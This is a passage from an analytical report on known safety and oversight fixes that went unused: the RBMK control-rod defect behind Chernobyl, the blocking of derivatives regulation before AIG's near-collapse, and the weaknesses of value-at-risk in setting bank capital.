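NIKIET's chief design engineer made a more specific proposal on 22 February 1977. He suggested that an emergency signal should drive the RBMK's few short rods, which entered from below, into the lower part of the core. This would have put absorber where the descending displacers added reactivity. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never received the change. INSAG dated the discovery of the positive scram effect to 1983, but Steinberg's commission described the 1977 proposal as a way to offset the effect. If the commission was right, the designers knew of it six years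 earlier.

The measurements came in November and December 1983, when physicists were starting up Chernobyl 4 and the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. Lowering a single rod from the top added up to 0.01β, and lowering the 24 emergency rods together added 0.03β. These are small amounts, and when the physicists dropped all the rods at once, including those already partly inserted, they saw no increase at all. The start-up teams still proposed three changes:

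- a limit on how far operators could raise the manual rods;
- a redesign that left no water under the displacer;
- channels cooled by a thin film of water instead of a full column.

On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the effect was extremely dangerous. If power fell to half, for example because one of the two turbines stopped, the margin would shrink and the neutron distribution would become distorted. An emergency shutdown might then raise reactivity. The institute added that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations" and called for that analysis, a redesign of the rods and a temporary limit on how many could be fully raised.

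NIKIET replied to the problem on 2 February 1984 in a letter signed by its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov. The recipients included the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants. Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, has an English translation. Its introduction credits the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the letterhead and signature are the designer's. Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and listed several remedies:

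- Operators should fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.
- Plants should collect the methods of their best operators and write them into the instructions for raising rods.
- Engineers should work on a longer link between rod and displacer, which would remove the water column at the bottom.
- The designers should reconsider rods without displacers in film-cooled channels. They had dropped this version years before because it had not had enough testing, and Cherkashov thought that there was now enough experience to return to it.
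- A core one metre shorter would be the radical solution, and would also save uranium.

He also explained why the problem did not seem urgent. He thought reactivity could rise only if the neutrons were concentrated low in the core and the rods started from the very top. In practice, a few dozen rods were always partly inserted, which hid the effect.

Nobody changed the rods or added the 150-rod limit to the operating procedures. In December 1984 a government council approved measures to bring the older RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its experts had left out several of the reactor characteristics that later destroyed Unit 4.

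### The night of 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a safety test. Engineers hoped that if a plant lost outside power, a turbine could briefly drive the cooling pumps as it spun down. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test, and later attempts had not settled whether this would work.

Operators began to lower the power on 25 April. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to keep generating, so the reactor ran at half power for most of the day. After midnight, while an engineer was switching between control systems, power collapsed from about 500 megawatts to 30, in a reactor rated at 3,200. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To overcome it and bring power back to 200 megawatts, the operators raised nearly all the rods. Engineers later calculated the margin at six to eight rods. The computer that calculated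 the margin during operation was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation and had become unreliable that night, so the operators probably did not know how low the margin was.

The test began at 01:23:04. For the next 36 seconds, Steinberg's commission found, nothing on the instruments required anyone to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, about as long as the displacers needed to clear the bottom of the core, alarms went off because power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel broke up in the lower core and several channels burst. The escaping steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, and the rods jammed about halfway down.

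Cherkashov's conditions for the danger, which included neutrons being concentrated low in the core, turned out to be too narrow. On the night of the accident the neutrons formed two peaks, the larger one near the top. Xenon in the middle had almost split the core into two separate reactors, and the lower one could run away by itself. INSAG concluded that in such a core the rods could shift the reaction downwards regardless of its earlier distribution. So in 1984 the designers knew of the defect and how to remove it, but not all the circumstances in which it could destroy a reactor.

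### What the fixes would have done

Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet authorities announced the main safety measures for the remaining RBMKs. They ordered 30 extra absorbers for each core, a number later raised to 80. They doubled the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30 and set the normal margin at 43 to 48. They also reset the upper limit switches so that all the rods entering from above would always stay 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they installed new rods with longer absorbers and no water column at the bottom, and added 24 fast rods that could enter the core within two and a half seconds. Steinberg's commission took the speed of the announcement as a sign that the designers had already known how to make the reactor safer.

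The limit on fully raised rods proposed in 1984 would have been a poor substitute. Few neutrons reach the edge of the core, so a rod inserted only half a metre does very little. The rule would have let operators fully raise 150 rods and barely insert the other 61. Steinberg's commission calculated that this would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, lower than on the night of the accident. The rule might still have helped if it had made the operators ask what it was for. But they were already breaking the 15-rod limit, and nothing in the proposal would have stopped them automatically.

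Resetting the top switches was a much better interim fix. Starting the rods 1.2 metres down leaves almost none of the 1.25 metres of water at the bottom, and it uses the existing rods. The drawback is that rods in the core waste neutrons. Together with the extra absorbers, the higher margin meant that plants needed richer fuel. Even so, the Soviet Union made the change weeks after the accident and could probably have made it in 1984.

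Redesigning the rods to leave no water under the displacer would have removed the defect entirely, because the displacer would have had no water to push out. By this report's definitions, the redesign was a known fix but not a verified remedy, because nobody had carried out NIKIET's proposal for an experimental rod with a 7-metre absorber. The lack of verification matters less here than it did for the shuttle's joint, because the physicists had measured the effect and agreed on its cause, and the first draft of the RBMK, in 1965, had included rods and displacers long enough to cover the whole core.

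It is a little less certain that new rods would have prevented the accident. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute examined 13 possible scenarios and found that only the effect of the rods fitted the recorded data. But INSAG thought that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge, and computer models gave very different estimates of the rods' effect. The NIKIET model gave a power surge of three and a half times the starting level, a second model nine times and the Kurchatov model about eighty. NIKIET's engineers concluded in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. But NIKIET had designed the rods, so it had a reason to blame another cause, and its conclusion rested on a calculation that was very sensitive to its inputs. In another study, a 20 per cent variation in the initial distribution of power was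 enough to change the surge after six and a half seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level.

Rods without the defect would probably have saved Unit 4 that night, but the RBMK would still have been a dangerous reactor. A burst channel or failed pumps could have caused a nearly identical accident through the void coefficient, and rods that took 18 seconds to insert might have been too slow to stop it. The fast shutdown system that the Kurchatov Institute had wanted since 1976 was meant to address that larger danger.

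### The operators' share of the blame

At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the plant's staff. INSAG accepted most of this account that year and withdrew much of it in 1992.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | What INSAG concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
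| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade it, but the flow in some pumps was over the limit |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a turbine signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
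| They let the margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had understood |

INSAG also faulted the operators. They had planned the test for 700 megawatts or more, but when they could not reach that level, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. INSAG called this the most reprehensible of their actions. It also said that with nearly all the rods at the top, the shutdown system would have worked badly even without the defect.

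INSAG had blamed the collapse in power on an operator's mistake. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for his part in it, disputed this and told the group that the control system had not worked properly. Steinberg's commission wrote in one passage that an engineer had failed to correct an imbalance quickly enough, but in another that the cause was unknown.

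Steinberg has since gone further in defending the staff. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor was under automatic control with no alarms showing, and that the operator pressed the button simply because the test was over. In his view, most of the operators' errors did not contribute to the explosion. His commission was more cautious in 1991. It could not establish why the operator had pressed the button, and it largely blamed the scale of the disaster on the loss of power and the effort to restore it.

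Steinberg's background at the plant may incline him towards the operators, but a second Soviet report, also printed by INSAG, supports him on the main point. The group that wrote it included the directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute. Although they had strong reasons not to admit it, they acknowledged that an RBMK's shutdown system was too slow and could add reactivity when the margin was too low.

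The commission also described how the accident could have happened without any misconduct. If an automatic system had cut a reactor from full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, to between 200 and 300 megawatts, xenon could have taken the margin below 15 within about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, which could have caused the explosion. Unit 4's operators broke an important rule and improvised when they should have stopped, but nobody could expect them to guess that the emergency button might increase the power.

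### Why the fixes went unused

INSAG attributed the inaction after 1983 to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The belief was sincere, and Cherkashov had some evidence for it, since the full drop of rods at Ignalina had not raised reactivity. The designers never worked out how bad the consequences could be, partly because adequate three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. But the Kurchatov Institute had asked for a careful analysis in December 1983, and nobody completed one in the two years and four months before the accident. This suggests that the missing knowledge was itself a result of how the institutions worked.

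Secrecy made matters worse. Steinberg describes the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, as an empire with its own closed cities and "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". Cherkashov's letter identified several of its recipients only by post-box number. But secrecy was not the only problem, because the letter did reach the director of the Chernobyl plant. Plant managers had a recommendation from the designer, yet the operating procedures stayed the same and nobody explained the danger to the operators. At Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl on 25 April 1986, operators ran the reactor for hours with fewer than 15 rods. This was normalisation of deviance, made easier because they did not know what the limit was for.

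The secrecy continued after the accident. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the rods and the large void coefficient had caused the accident. Eight days later he wrote to the country's leaders. In June a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov nevertheless blamed the accident on staff errors. Soviet experts first acknowledged abroad that the scram could have a positive effect in 1987, after Western analysts had publicly suggested it.

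No regulator was in a position to require a fix. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It had approved the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 in 1975. The rules allowed a reactor in which a rise in power tended to cause a further rise only if its designers explicitly proved that it was safe, and they had not done so. Steinberg's commission found that the design violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. The safety report listed none of these violations, so nobody had to compensate for them.

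Responsibility was also divided. The Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl but needed clearance from the design institute, the scientific supervisor and others for any important change, and those bodies were not responsible for the plant's safety. Either side could fail to act on a proposal without breaking a rule. Production goals discouraged change too. Steinberg says that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so it could export more oil and gas, and that it chose the RBMK because its factories could not mass-produce the steel vessels that the alternative required. The RBMK's designers avoided abrupt shutdowns where they could, because the plants supplied a large share of the grid's electricity.

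INSAG summed up these failings as a lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined in 1986 for the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant. It later defined the term by the dedication and personal responsibility of everyone whose work affects safety. In 1992 it applied the term to the designers, ministries and regulators as well as the staff, and concluded that the whole Soviet nuclear industry had lacked it. The term's breadth makes it less useful for preventing a particular accident, because almost any failure can be called poor safety culture afterwards. A regulator outside the ministry, with the power to keep Chernobyl 4 shut until somebody had dealt with the start-up measurements, would have been a more definite remedy.

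## Blocked oversight of over-the-counter derivatives, 1994 to 2010

Unlike the Soviet nuclear industry, which had no regulator strong enough to demand a fix, American finance had several strong regulators. But in 1998 the heads of three agencies worked together to stop a fourth agency from changing its rules on over-the-counter derivatives. In 2008 such contracts helped bring the insurer American International Group (AIG) close to bankruptcy, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

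### Swaps, margin and clearing

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In a swap, the parties exchange payments over a period. For example, a bank might pay a fixed interest rate on $100 million and receive a rate that follows the market. The $100 million is called the notional amount and never changes hands. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular bond or loan goes bad. Margin is collateral that backs these promises. Initial margin is deposited at the start, and the losing side pays variation margin as the contract moves against it. In central clearing, a clearing house steps between the two parties, collects margin from both and shares any remaining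 loss from a default among its members.

Suppose a firm with $50 million sells ten banks protection on $100 million of bonds each, for a fee of 0.1 per cent a year. It earns $1 million a year and has promised to pay up to $1 billion. If the bonds weaken until each contract would cost $10 million to replace, the firm is down $100 million, twice what it owns. Without margin, it has paid nothing yet, and no bank can see what it sold to the others. An initial margin of 2 per cent would have tied up $20 million to earn that $1 million and limited the firm to selling $2.5 billion of protection. Variation margin would have made it start paying as soon as prices moved.

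### The General Accounting Office's proposal of 1994

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the derivatives market after several companies lost heavily in it. GAO (1994) found that 15 large American dealers did much of the over-the-counter business and were closely linked, so the failure of one could endanger the others, including insured banks. Banks that dealt in derivatives had to hold capital against losses, but the derivatives affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies did not. In *Financial Derivatives*, Comptroller General Charles Bowsher (1994) told a House subcommittee that the insurers' affiliates had no federal oversight, although insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992. He asked Congress to require federal safety regulation of every major dealer and warned that taxpayers might otherwise have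 to pay for a bailout.

Most large dealers called the proposal unfounded, according to American Banker's *GAO's Calls for Federal Regulation of Derivatives Are Unfounded*, though a few market participants wanted more oversight. Congress did not act. GAO's online record of its recommendations, *Financial Derivatives* (1994), now lists the main one as "Closed – Not Implemented". The reasons given are that six big securities firms had adopted voluntary standards and that, without a major market catastrophe, the matter no longer seemed urgent. None of the six was an insurer, and GAO's follow-up review in November 1996, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), still described the insurers' affiliates as unregulated.

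### The concept release of May 1998

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are standardised, exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. In 1993 it exempted most privately negotiated swaps from its rules, except those against fraud and manipulation. On 7 May 1998 it announced a review, and Brooksley Born, a lawyer who had become its chair in 1996, said the market had changed enough to justify one (CFTC, 1998).

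The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, which regulators use to gather opinions before deciding whether to propose a rule. Its 75 questions covered subjects such as clearing, capital, record-keeping and reports to regulators. The commissioners wrote that they had "no preconceived result in mind" and might relax the existing rules instead of tightening them. Any new restriction would not apply to existing contracts. They also suggested that capital requirements for dealers might be unnecessary. The release had no section on margin for contracts outside a clearing house, and it did not mention credit default swaps. Barbara Holum, the one commissioner who voted against it, thought it explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

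Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced the same day that they had "grave concerns". They had already clashed with Born at a meeting in April. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes that meeting, drawing on documents that the Clinton presidential archive later released. In June they asked Congress to temporarily bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

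Their stated reason was that the release cast doubt on existing contracts. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, gave the fullest explanation in July, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were legally futures or something similar. But the law required futures to trade on an exchange, and a 1982 agreement between the CFTC and the SEC, which Congress had written into law, banned futures on most individual securities. The CFTC could not waive that ban. If swaps were futures, then swaps tied to company shares or bonds, including credit derivatives, might be "illegal and unenforceable", and the losing side could refuse to pay. The SEC made a similar point about the CFTC's jurisdiction in its testimony, and the Treasury Department repeated a claim by the dealers' trade association that earlier doubts of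 this kind had driven much of the swaps business abroad.

The legal problem was real, but it predated Born's release, because Congress had never settled whether a swap was a future. The CFTC had also stated that every existing exemption remained in force. The evidence that the release did damage was weak. Summers offered three examples, all hearsay, of firms that had delayed transactions, withdrawn from a business or chosen to operate in Britain.

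Summers also objected more broadly. He argued that the government regulated financial instruments to protect small investors or prevent manipulation, and that neither reason applied to contracts between sophisticated institutions over things like interest rates. He concluded that anyone who wanted more regulation had to prove the need for it. He left out the main argument of 1994, that the failure of one dealer could hurt firms that had never traded with it. Even a sophisticated bank that can protect itself can lack a reason to consider the damage its failure would do to others.

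Born told a House committee on 24 July that a bill before it would stop the CFTC from acting even in an emergency. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998) gives her reasons. The same day, the CFTC agreed not to propose new rules on swaps until Congress returned the following year.

### Long-Term Capital Management and the Act of 2000

An emergency came within two months. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Connecticut, had begun 1998 with nearly $5 billion of investors' money and held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. Its reputation was so good that dealers often took no initial margin from it. When Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, the fund's bets lost money at the same time. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that dealers would all try to close out their contracts at once, so it brought the fund's main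 creditors together. On 23 September, 14 firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

Born called the episode a wake-up call. Congress nevertheless passed the moratorium in October, restricting the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and freezing the legal status of existing swaps. Born left office in June 1999. The near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management did not clearly vindicate her release, because the private rescue worked and cost taxpayers nothing, and the fund had also borrowed heavily in ordinary markets. But its creditors were the sophisticated institutions that Summers had trusted to protect themselves, and they had lent without knowing how much it owed the others.

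*Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), published in November by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforces, which would permanently end the doubt about their validity. Summers, by then Treasury secretary, signed it with Greenspan, Levitt and Born's successor, William Rainer. It also recommended that Congress remove legal obstacles to clearing houses for swaps, on the ground that clearing reduces the danger that one failure will spread, and put every such clearing house under a regulator.

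According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, Congress broadly followed this approach. President Clinton signed the Act on 21 December 2000. It put most swaps between large parties beyond the CFTC's rules, stopped the SEC from regulating swaps tied to securities except to police fraud and similar abuses, and overrode state gambling laws that might have invalidated them. It allowed clearing but did not require it. Clearing houses for credit default swaps did not open until 2009, after the crisis, although the law had allowed them for eight years. Dealers earned more on private contracts whose prices customers could not easily compare, and each firm could leave others to bear the cost of a wider collapse.

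The worry about legal uncertainty explains the opposition to Born's release better than it explains the Act. Congress could have declared swaps valid and, in the same law, given some agency the power to require margin on them. The Working Group acknowledged that swaps might need regulation later, but the market it described barely included the contracts that would matter most. By its figures, interest rate and currency contracts made up 98 per cent of the market at the end of 1998, and nearly all the rest were linked to shares and commodities.

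### AIG's swaps and the rescue

Credit default swaps grew to about $58 trillion in notional value by the end of 2007. AIG had sold protection on $527 billion of debt through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which was the kind of insurance affiliate that the GAO had wanted Congress to regulate. Most of this protection helped European banks reduce the capital they had to hold. The dangerous part was about $78 billion of protection on collateralised debt obligations. These are securities backed by pools of other debts, which here were largely American mortgages. AIG covered only the safest layers of these pools, and its managers thought a loss was almost impossible. They set aside no reserves for losses and bought little protection of their own.

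AIG had an excellent credit rating, so its customers asked for no initial margin. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured securities lost enough value or if its own rating fell. Goldman Sachs made the first large demand in July 2007, for $1.8 billion, and AIG posted $450 million two weeks later. Several senior executives, including the chief risk officer, later told investigators they had not known of these terms until the demands arrived. By the end of July 2008, AIG had posted $16.5 billion.

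On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The company estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice for its derivatives alone. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80 per cent. Later aid included a fund that bought the mortgage-backed securities from AIG's customers. Including the collateral they already held, the customers received the full face value of about $62 billion. The Treasury eventually reported a gain of $22.7 billion on the whole rescue, but that figure does not measure the risk the government took in 2008.

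### The clearing and margin rules of 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. It gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over those tied to single securities or small groups of them. Parties must clear the standardised swaps that regulators designate. Dealers must hold capital, report their trades and collect margin on swaps that do not go through a clearing house. Most companies that use swaps to hedge business risks are exempt. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, and regulators phased in initial margin for uncleared swaps between September 2016 and September 2022.

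By 1998, futures exchanges had relied on margin and clearing for decades, so these were a verified remedy for standard contracts with a visible price. But AIG's swaps were custom-made and insured securities that rarely traded, and AIG and Goldman Sachs argued for months about what those securities were worth. Clearing also concentrates risk, as both Born's release and the Working Group had pointed out. The body that guaranteed stock index futures in Hong Kong collapsed in the crash of October 1987 and had to be rescued.

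### Whether oversight would have prevented the collapse

Born's release could not by itself have stopped AIG. The CFTC would first have had to propose a rule, defend it in court and establish that swaps were within its jurisdiction. Even if it had won, AIG's swaps covered securities on which futures were illegal, and the CFTC had no power to make an exception, so regulating the swaps sensibly would have required a new law. The release's questions about clearing were also aimed mainly at simple, standardised products, unlike AIG's swaps.

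The 1994 proposal fits AIG better because it covered insurers' affiliates regardless of what they traded. But a federal supervisor might not have been enough. AIG had one from about 2000, when it acquired a savings bank and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision. That agency specialised in mortgage lenders, and its director later told investigators that he still had no idea in September 2008 how much AIG owed on its swaps.

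A margin requirement would have done more. Under the standard schedule that international regulators published in 2013, initial margin on a credit derivative is 5 per cent of the notional amount for contracts lasting two to five years and 10 per cent for longer ones. AIG would have had to post between $3.9 billion and $7.8 billion on the $78 billion tied mainly to mortgages, and between $26 billion and $53 billion on the whole $527 billion. It had about $96 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2007 and could have afforded the smaller amount, but fees of a small fraction of one per cent a year would hardly have justified even that, so it would almost certainly have sold much less. Daily variation margin would also have drained AIG's cash in 2007, when it could still raise money. That would have been painful, since demands for collateral finally broke the company, but the earlier demands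 would have been smaller.

AIG had another large weakness that no swap rule would have addressed. Its insurance subsidiaries lent out securities and invested the cash collateral in mortgage bonds, so they and the swap business were both betting on American housing. In September 2008 the borrowers wanted their cash back. Between the rescue and the end of the year, AIG paid them $43.7 billion, compared with about $49.5 billion that its swap customers received from AIG and the rescue fund.

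Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis. In the commission's January 2011 report, its six Democratic appointees concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly. They considered the 2000 Act a key turning point and believed AIG failed mainly because it sold so many credit default swaps without initial collateral, reserves or hedges. They wrote that capital and margin rules would have made that failure less likely.

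The four Republican appointees dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas rejected weak regulation as too simple an explanation, since banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. They blamed several causes, including a credit bubble, firms' concentrated bets on housing, and the danger that a large firm's failure would spread to its creditors. Margin is meant to limit that last danger. Peter Wallison, dissenting separately, blamed government housing policy for the spread of risky mortgages. He thought credit default swaps had played little part, and noted that only $5.2 billion changed hands when sellers of protection on Lehman settled their debts in October 2008. This is a good argument that not all such swaps were dangerous. It is also evidence that the ordinary safeguards worked, because many of those sellers had been posting collateral as Lehman's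 condition worsened, and their contracts largely cancelled one another out.

The dissenters are right that a margin rule would not have prevented the housing crash. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost tens of billions of dollars on their own holdings of similar mortgage securities, and regulators already supervised both firms, partly through the risk models used to set their capital. The majority has a stronger case about AIG, because a firm that has to put up billions in advance cannot make such promises so casually. A sound margin rule would probably have left the crisis much the same but made the government's rescue of AIG smaller, or perhaps unnecessary.

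Oversight was blocked partly by honest doubt about the law and partly by the belief that large institutions would protect their own interests, a belief that dealers encouraged and profited from. In October 2008 Greenspan admitted to a House committee that he had been partly wrong to rely on it. He agreed that credit default swaps had serious problems, but still thought most derivatives worked well. Levitt said in 2009 that he wished he had known Born better and had done more. Summers had asked in 1998 for clear evidence that the market needed regulation, but the government did not require dealers to report what they sold, so the dealers held most of the evidence.

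## Value-at-risk and its known weaknesses, 1996 to 2026

AIG's supervisors did not know how much it might owe on its swaps, but the supervisors of large banks did have a measure of trading risk, called value-at-risk. From 1998, it determined how much capital many banks held against trading losses. Critics described its main weaknesses well before 2007, when banks began to have dozens of days with losses larger than their models allowed for. It is much less clear what regulators should have adopted instead.

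### How value-at-risk set bank capital

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, chosen probability over a chosen period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99 per cent is $10 million, its model estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing more than that by tomorrow. Formally, for an uncertain loss L and a confidence level α, value-at-risk is the α-quantile of L, the smallest number x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α. Because it marks only where the worst 1 per cent of outcomes begins, the bank's figure would be the same whether those outcomes were losses of $11 million or $11 billion.

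Banks estimate value-at-risk mostly from recent prices. In the simplest method, a bank applies the market movements of each of the last 500 days to today's portfolio and uses roughly the fifth-worst result.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of national regulators whose standards take effect when each country writes them into its own rules. On 4 January 1996 it published an amendment on market risk, the danger of losing money when prices move. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) gave countries until the end of 1997 to apply it, and let them offer banks a choice between fixed charges and the bank's own model. According to the text published by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, a bank using its own model had to calculate value-at-risk every day at 99 per cent,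 for a ten-day period, from at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the larger of two amounts:

- the previous day's value-at-risk;
- three times the average value-at-risk of the last 60 business days.

Suppose a bank has a steady one-day value-at-risk of $10 million. Banks usually convert one day to ten by multiplying by the square root of ten, which assumes that each day's movement is independent of the last. That gives $31.6 million, and tripling it gives a charge of about $95 million. American regulators moved quickly, publishing their final rule on 6 September 1996, as the OCC's *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) records. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) shows that they went further than Basel required by making banks with significant market risk use their own models.

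Regulators back-tested the models by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Each day a bank lost more than its one-day value-at-risk counted as an exception. An accurate 99 per cent model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. Four or fewer exceptions brought no penalty. From five, the multiplier rose in steps, reaching its maximum of 4 at ten. An accurate model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing ten or more exceptions in a year, so a bank that reached ten almost certainly had a faulty model, yet its capital charge rose by only a third.

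### Two bonds and the worst 5 per cent

Suppose a bond has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. At 95 per cent confidence its value-at-risk is 0, because the chance of any loss is below 5 per cent. If someone holds two such bonds whose defaults are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, which is above 5 per cent. The chance that both default is 0.16 per cent, which is below it. The value-at-risk of the pair is therefore 100, although each bond alone has a value-at-risk of 0.

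Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. For a single bond, the loss is 100 in four of those five percentage points and zero in the fifth, so the average is 80. For the pair, the loss is 200 in 0.16 percentage points and 100 in the other 4.84, so the average is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5, or 103.2.

| Holding | Value-at-risk at 95% | Expected shortfall at 95% |
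|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Two different bonds | 100 | 103.2 |
| Twice as much of one bond | 0 | 160 |

A trader with a value-at-risk limit of 50 could not hold the two different bonds but could put everything into one of them, so the measure penalises diversification. The same problem occurs at the regulators' 99 per cent level with bonds that have a 0.8 per cent chance of default. A position that earns a little in most years and loses a great deal in a rare one, such as selling insurance against defaults, can have almost no value-at-risk.

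### What the critics warned about

Nassim Taleb, an options trader, attacked value-at-risk in an interview in the December 1996 and January 1997 issue of *Derivatives Strategy*. He thought that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of rare events from short price records, and that a misleading instrument was worse than none. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who became the best-known academic defender of value-at-risk, answered him. Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), where he wrote that the two agreed on much of the substance and differed mainly on what to do. He wanted to suspend value-at-risk as "potentially dangerous malpractice", whereas Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods.

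In *Take a chance on this*, a review of a book by Taleb, Jorion (2001) later conceded the central point, that recent data could not measure infrequent risks. But he argued that Taleb's alternative, imagining some scenarios and judging the worst loss in each, was no different from the stress tests that risk managers already ran, and was limited by how bad a scenario people could think of. This is a strong reply to Taleb's remedy but not to his criticism. A regulator who suspended value-at-risk would have needed another rule for setting capital, and Taleb had not supplied one.

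"Coherent Measures of Risk", published in 1999 by the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, listed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. One was subadditivity, which means that the risk of two holdings together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. In the bond example, value-at-risk fails this test because 100 is more than 0 + 0, while expected shortfall passes because 103.2 is less than 80 + 80. The paper proposed measures that average the losses beyond the quantile, and other researchers soon refined them into expected shortfall. By the early 2000s, researchers had proved that this alternative fixed value-at-risk's lack of subadditivity.

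Some of the critics also wrote to the Basel Committee when it asked for comments on its next set of rules, Basel II. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) objected that statistical models underestimated the risk of different assets falling together, and that the committee had passed over better measures. They also argued that value-at-risk could cause crashes, because risk depends partly on how everyone responds to it. If all banks are at their value-at-risk limits when markets become twice as volatile, every bank's figure doubles and every bank has to sell half its holdings. The sales push prices down and increase volatility, which puts the banks over their limits again. Daníelsson (2003) extended the argument and warned that tying capital requirements to measured risk might increase the danger both to single banks and to the whole system.

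Several institutions lost far more than their value-at-risk in 1998, when Russia's default nearly bankrupted Long-Term Capital Management, and some observers blamed the models. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, Jorion argued that this backlash misunderstood what the models were for. *VAR "not to blame" for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) quotes his conclusion that there was no evidence of such systems destabilising finance. The capital rule partly supports him, because the charge used a 60-day average, so doubling one day's figure raised the average by less than 2 per cent. But banks' internal trading limits used the daily figure, so the danger of forced selling came more from those limits than from the regulation.

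### Losses beyond the models in 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS is usually reported to have had 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, while an accurate model would produce two or three a year. These counts are second-hand, but even ten would have been too many. In August 2007 the finance director of Goldman Sachs said that the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily results followed the normal distribution, a loss of even five standard deviations would occur about once in 14,000 years. Bad luck is a poor explanation for results this improbable, so the models were wrong.

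Back-testing had given little warning. A 2002 study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found that value-at-risk forecasts at six large American banks had generally been too high. Losses exceeded the forecasts on only a few days, but those days came close together, mainly in the autumn of 1998, and some of the excess losses were very large. A test that counts such days over a year can pass a model that fails only in a crisis.

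The exceptions at UBS were also a small part of the problem. In April 2008 the bank reported to its shareholders on how it had lost $18.7 billion on American housing by the end of 2007. Much of the loss came from the safest layers of mortgage securities, the same kind of asset that AIG had insured. UBS bought protection for just 2 to 4 per cent of the value of many of these holdings, treated them as fully hedged, and entered their risk as zero. It measured the risk of other holdings using five years of prices for top-rated securities. Those prices had hardly moved, so even unhedged holdings added little to the bank's value-at-risk.

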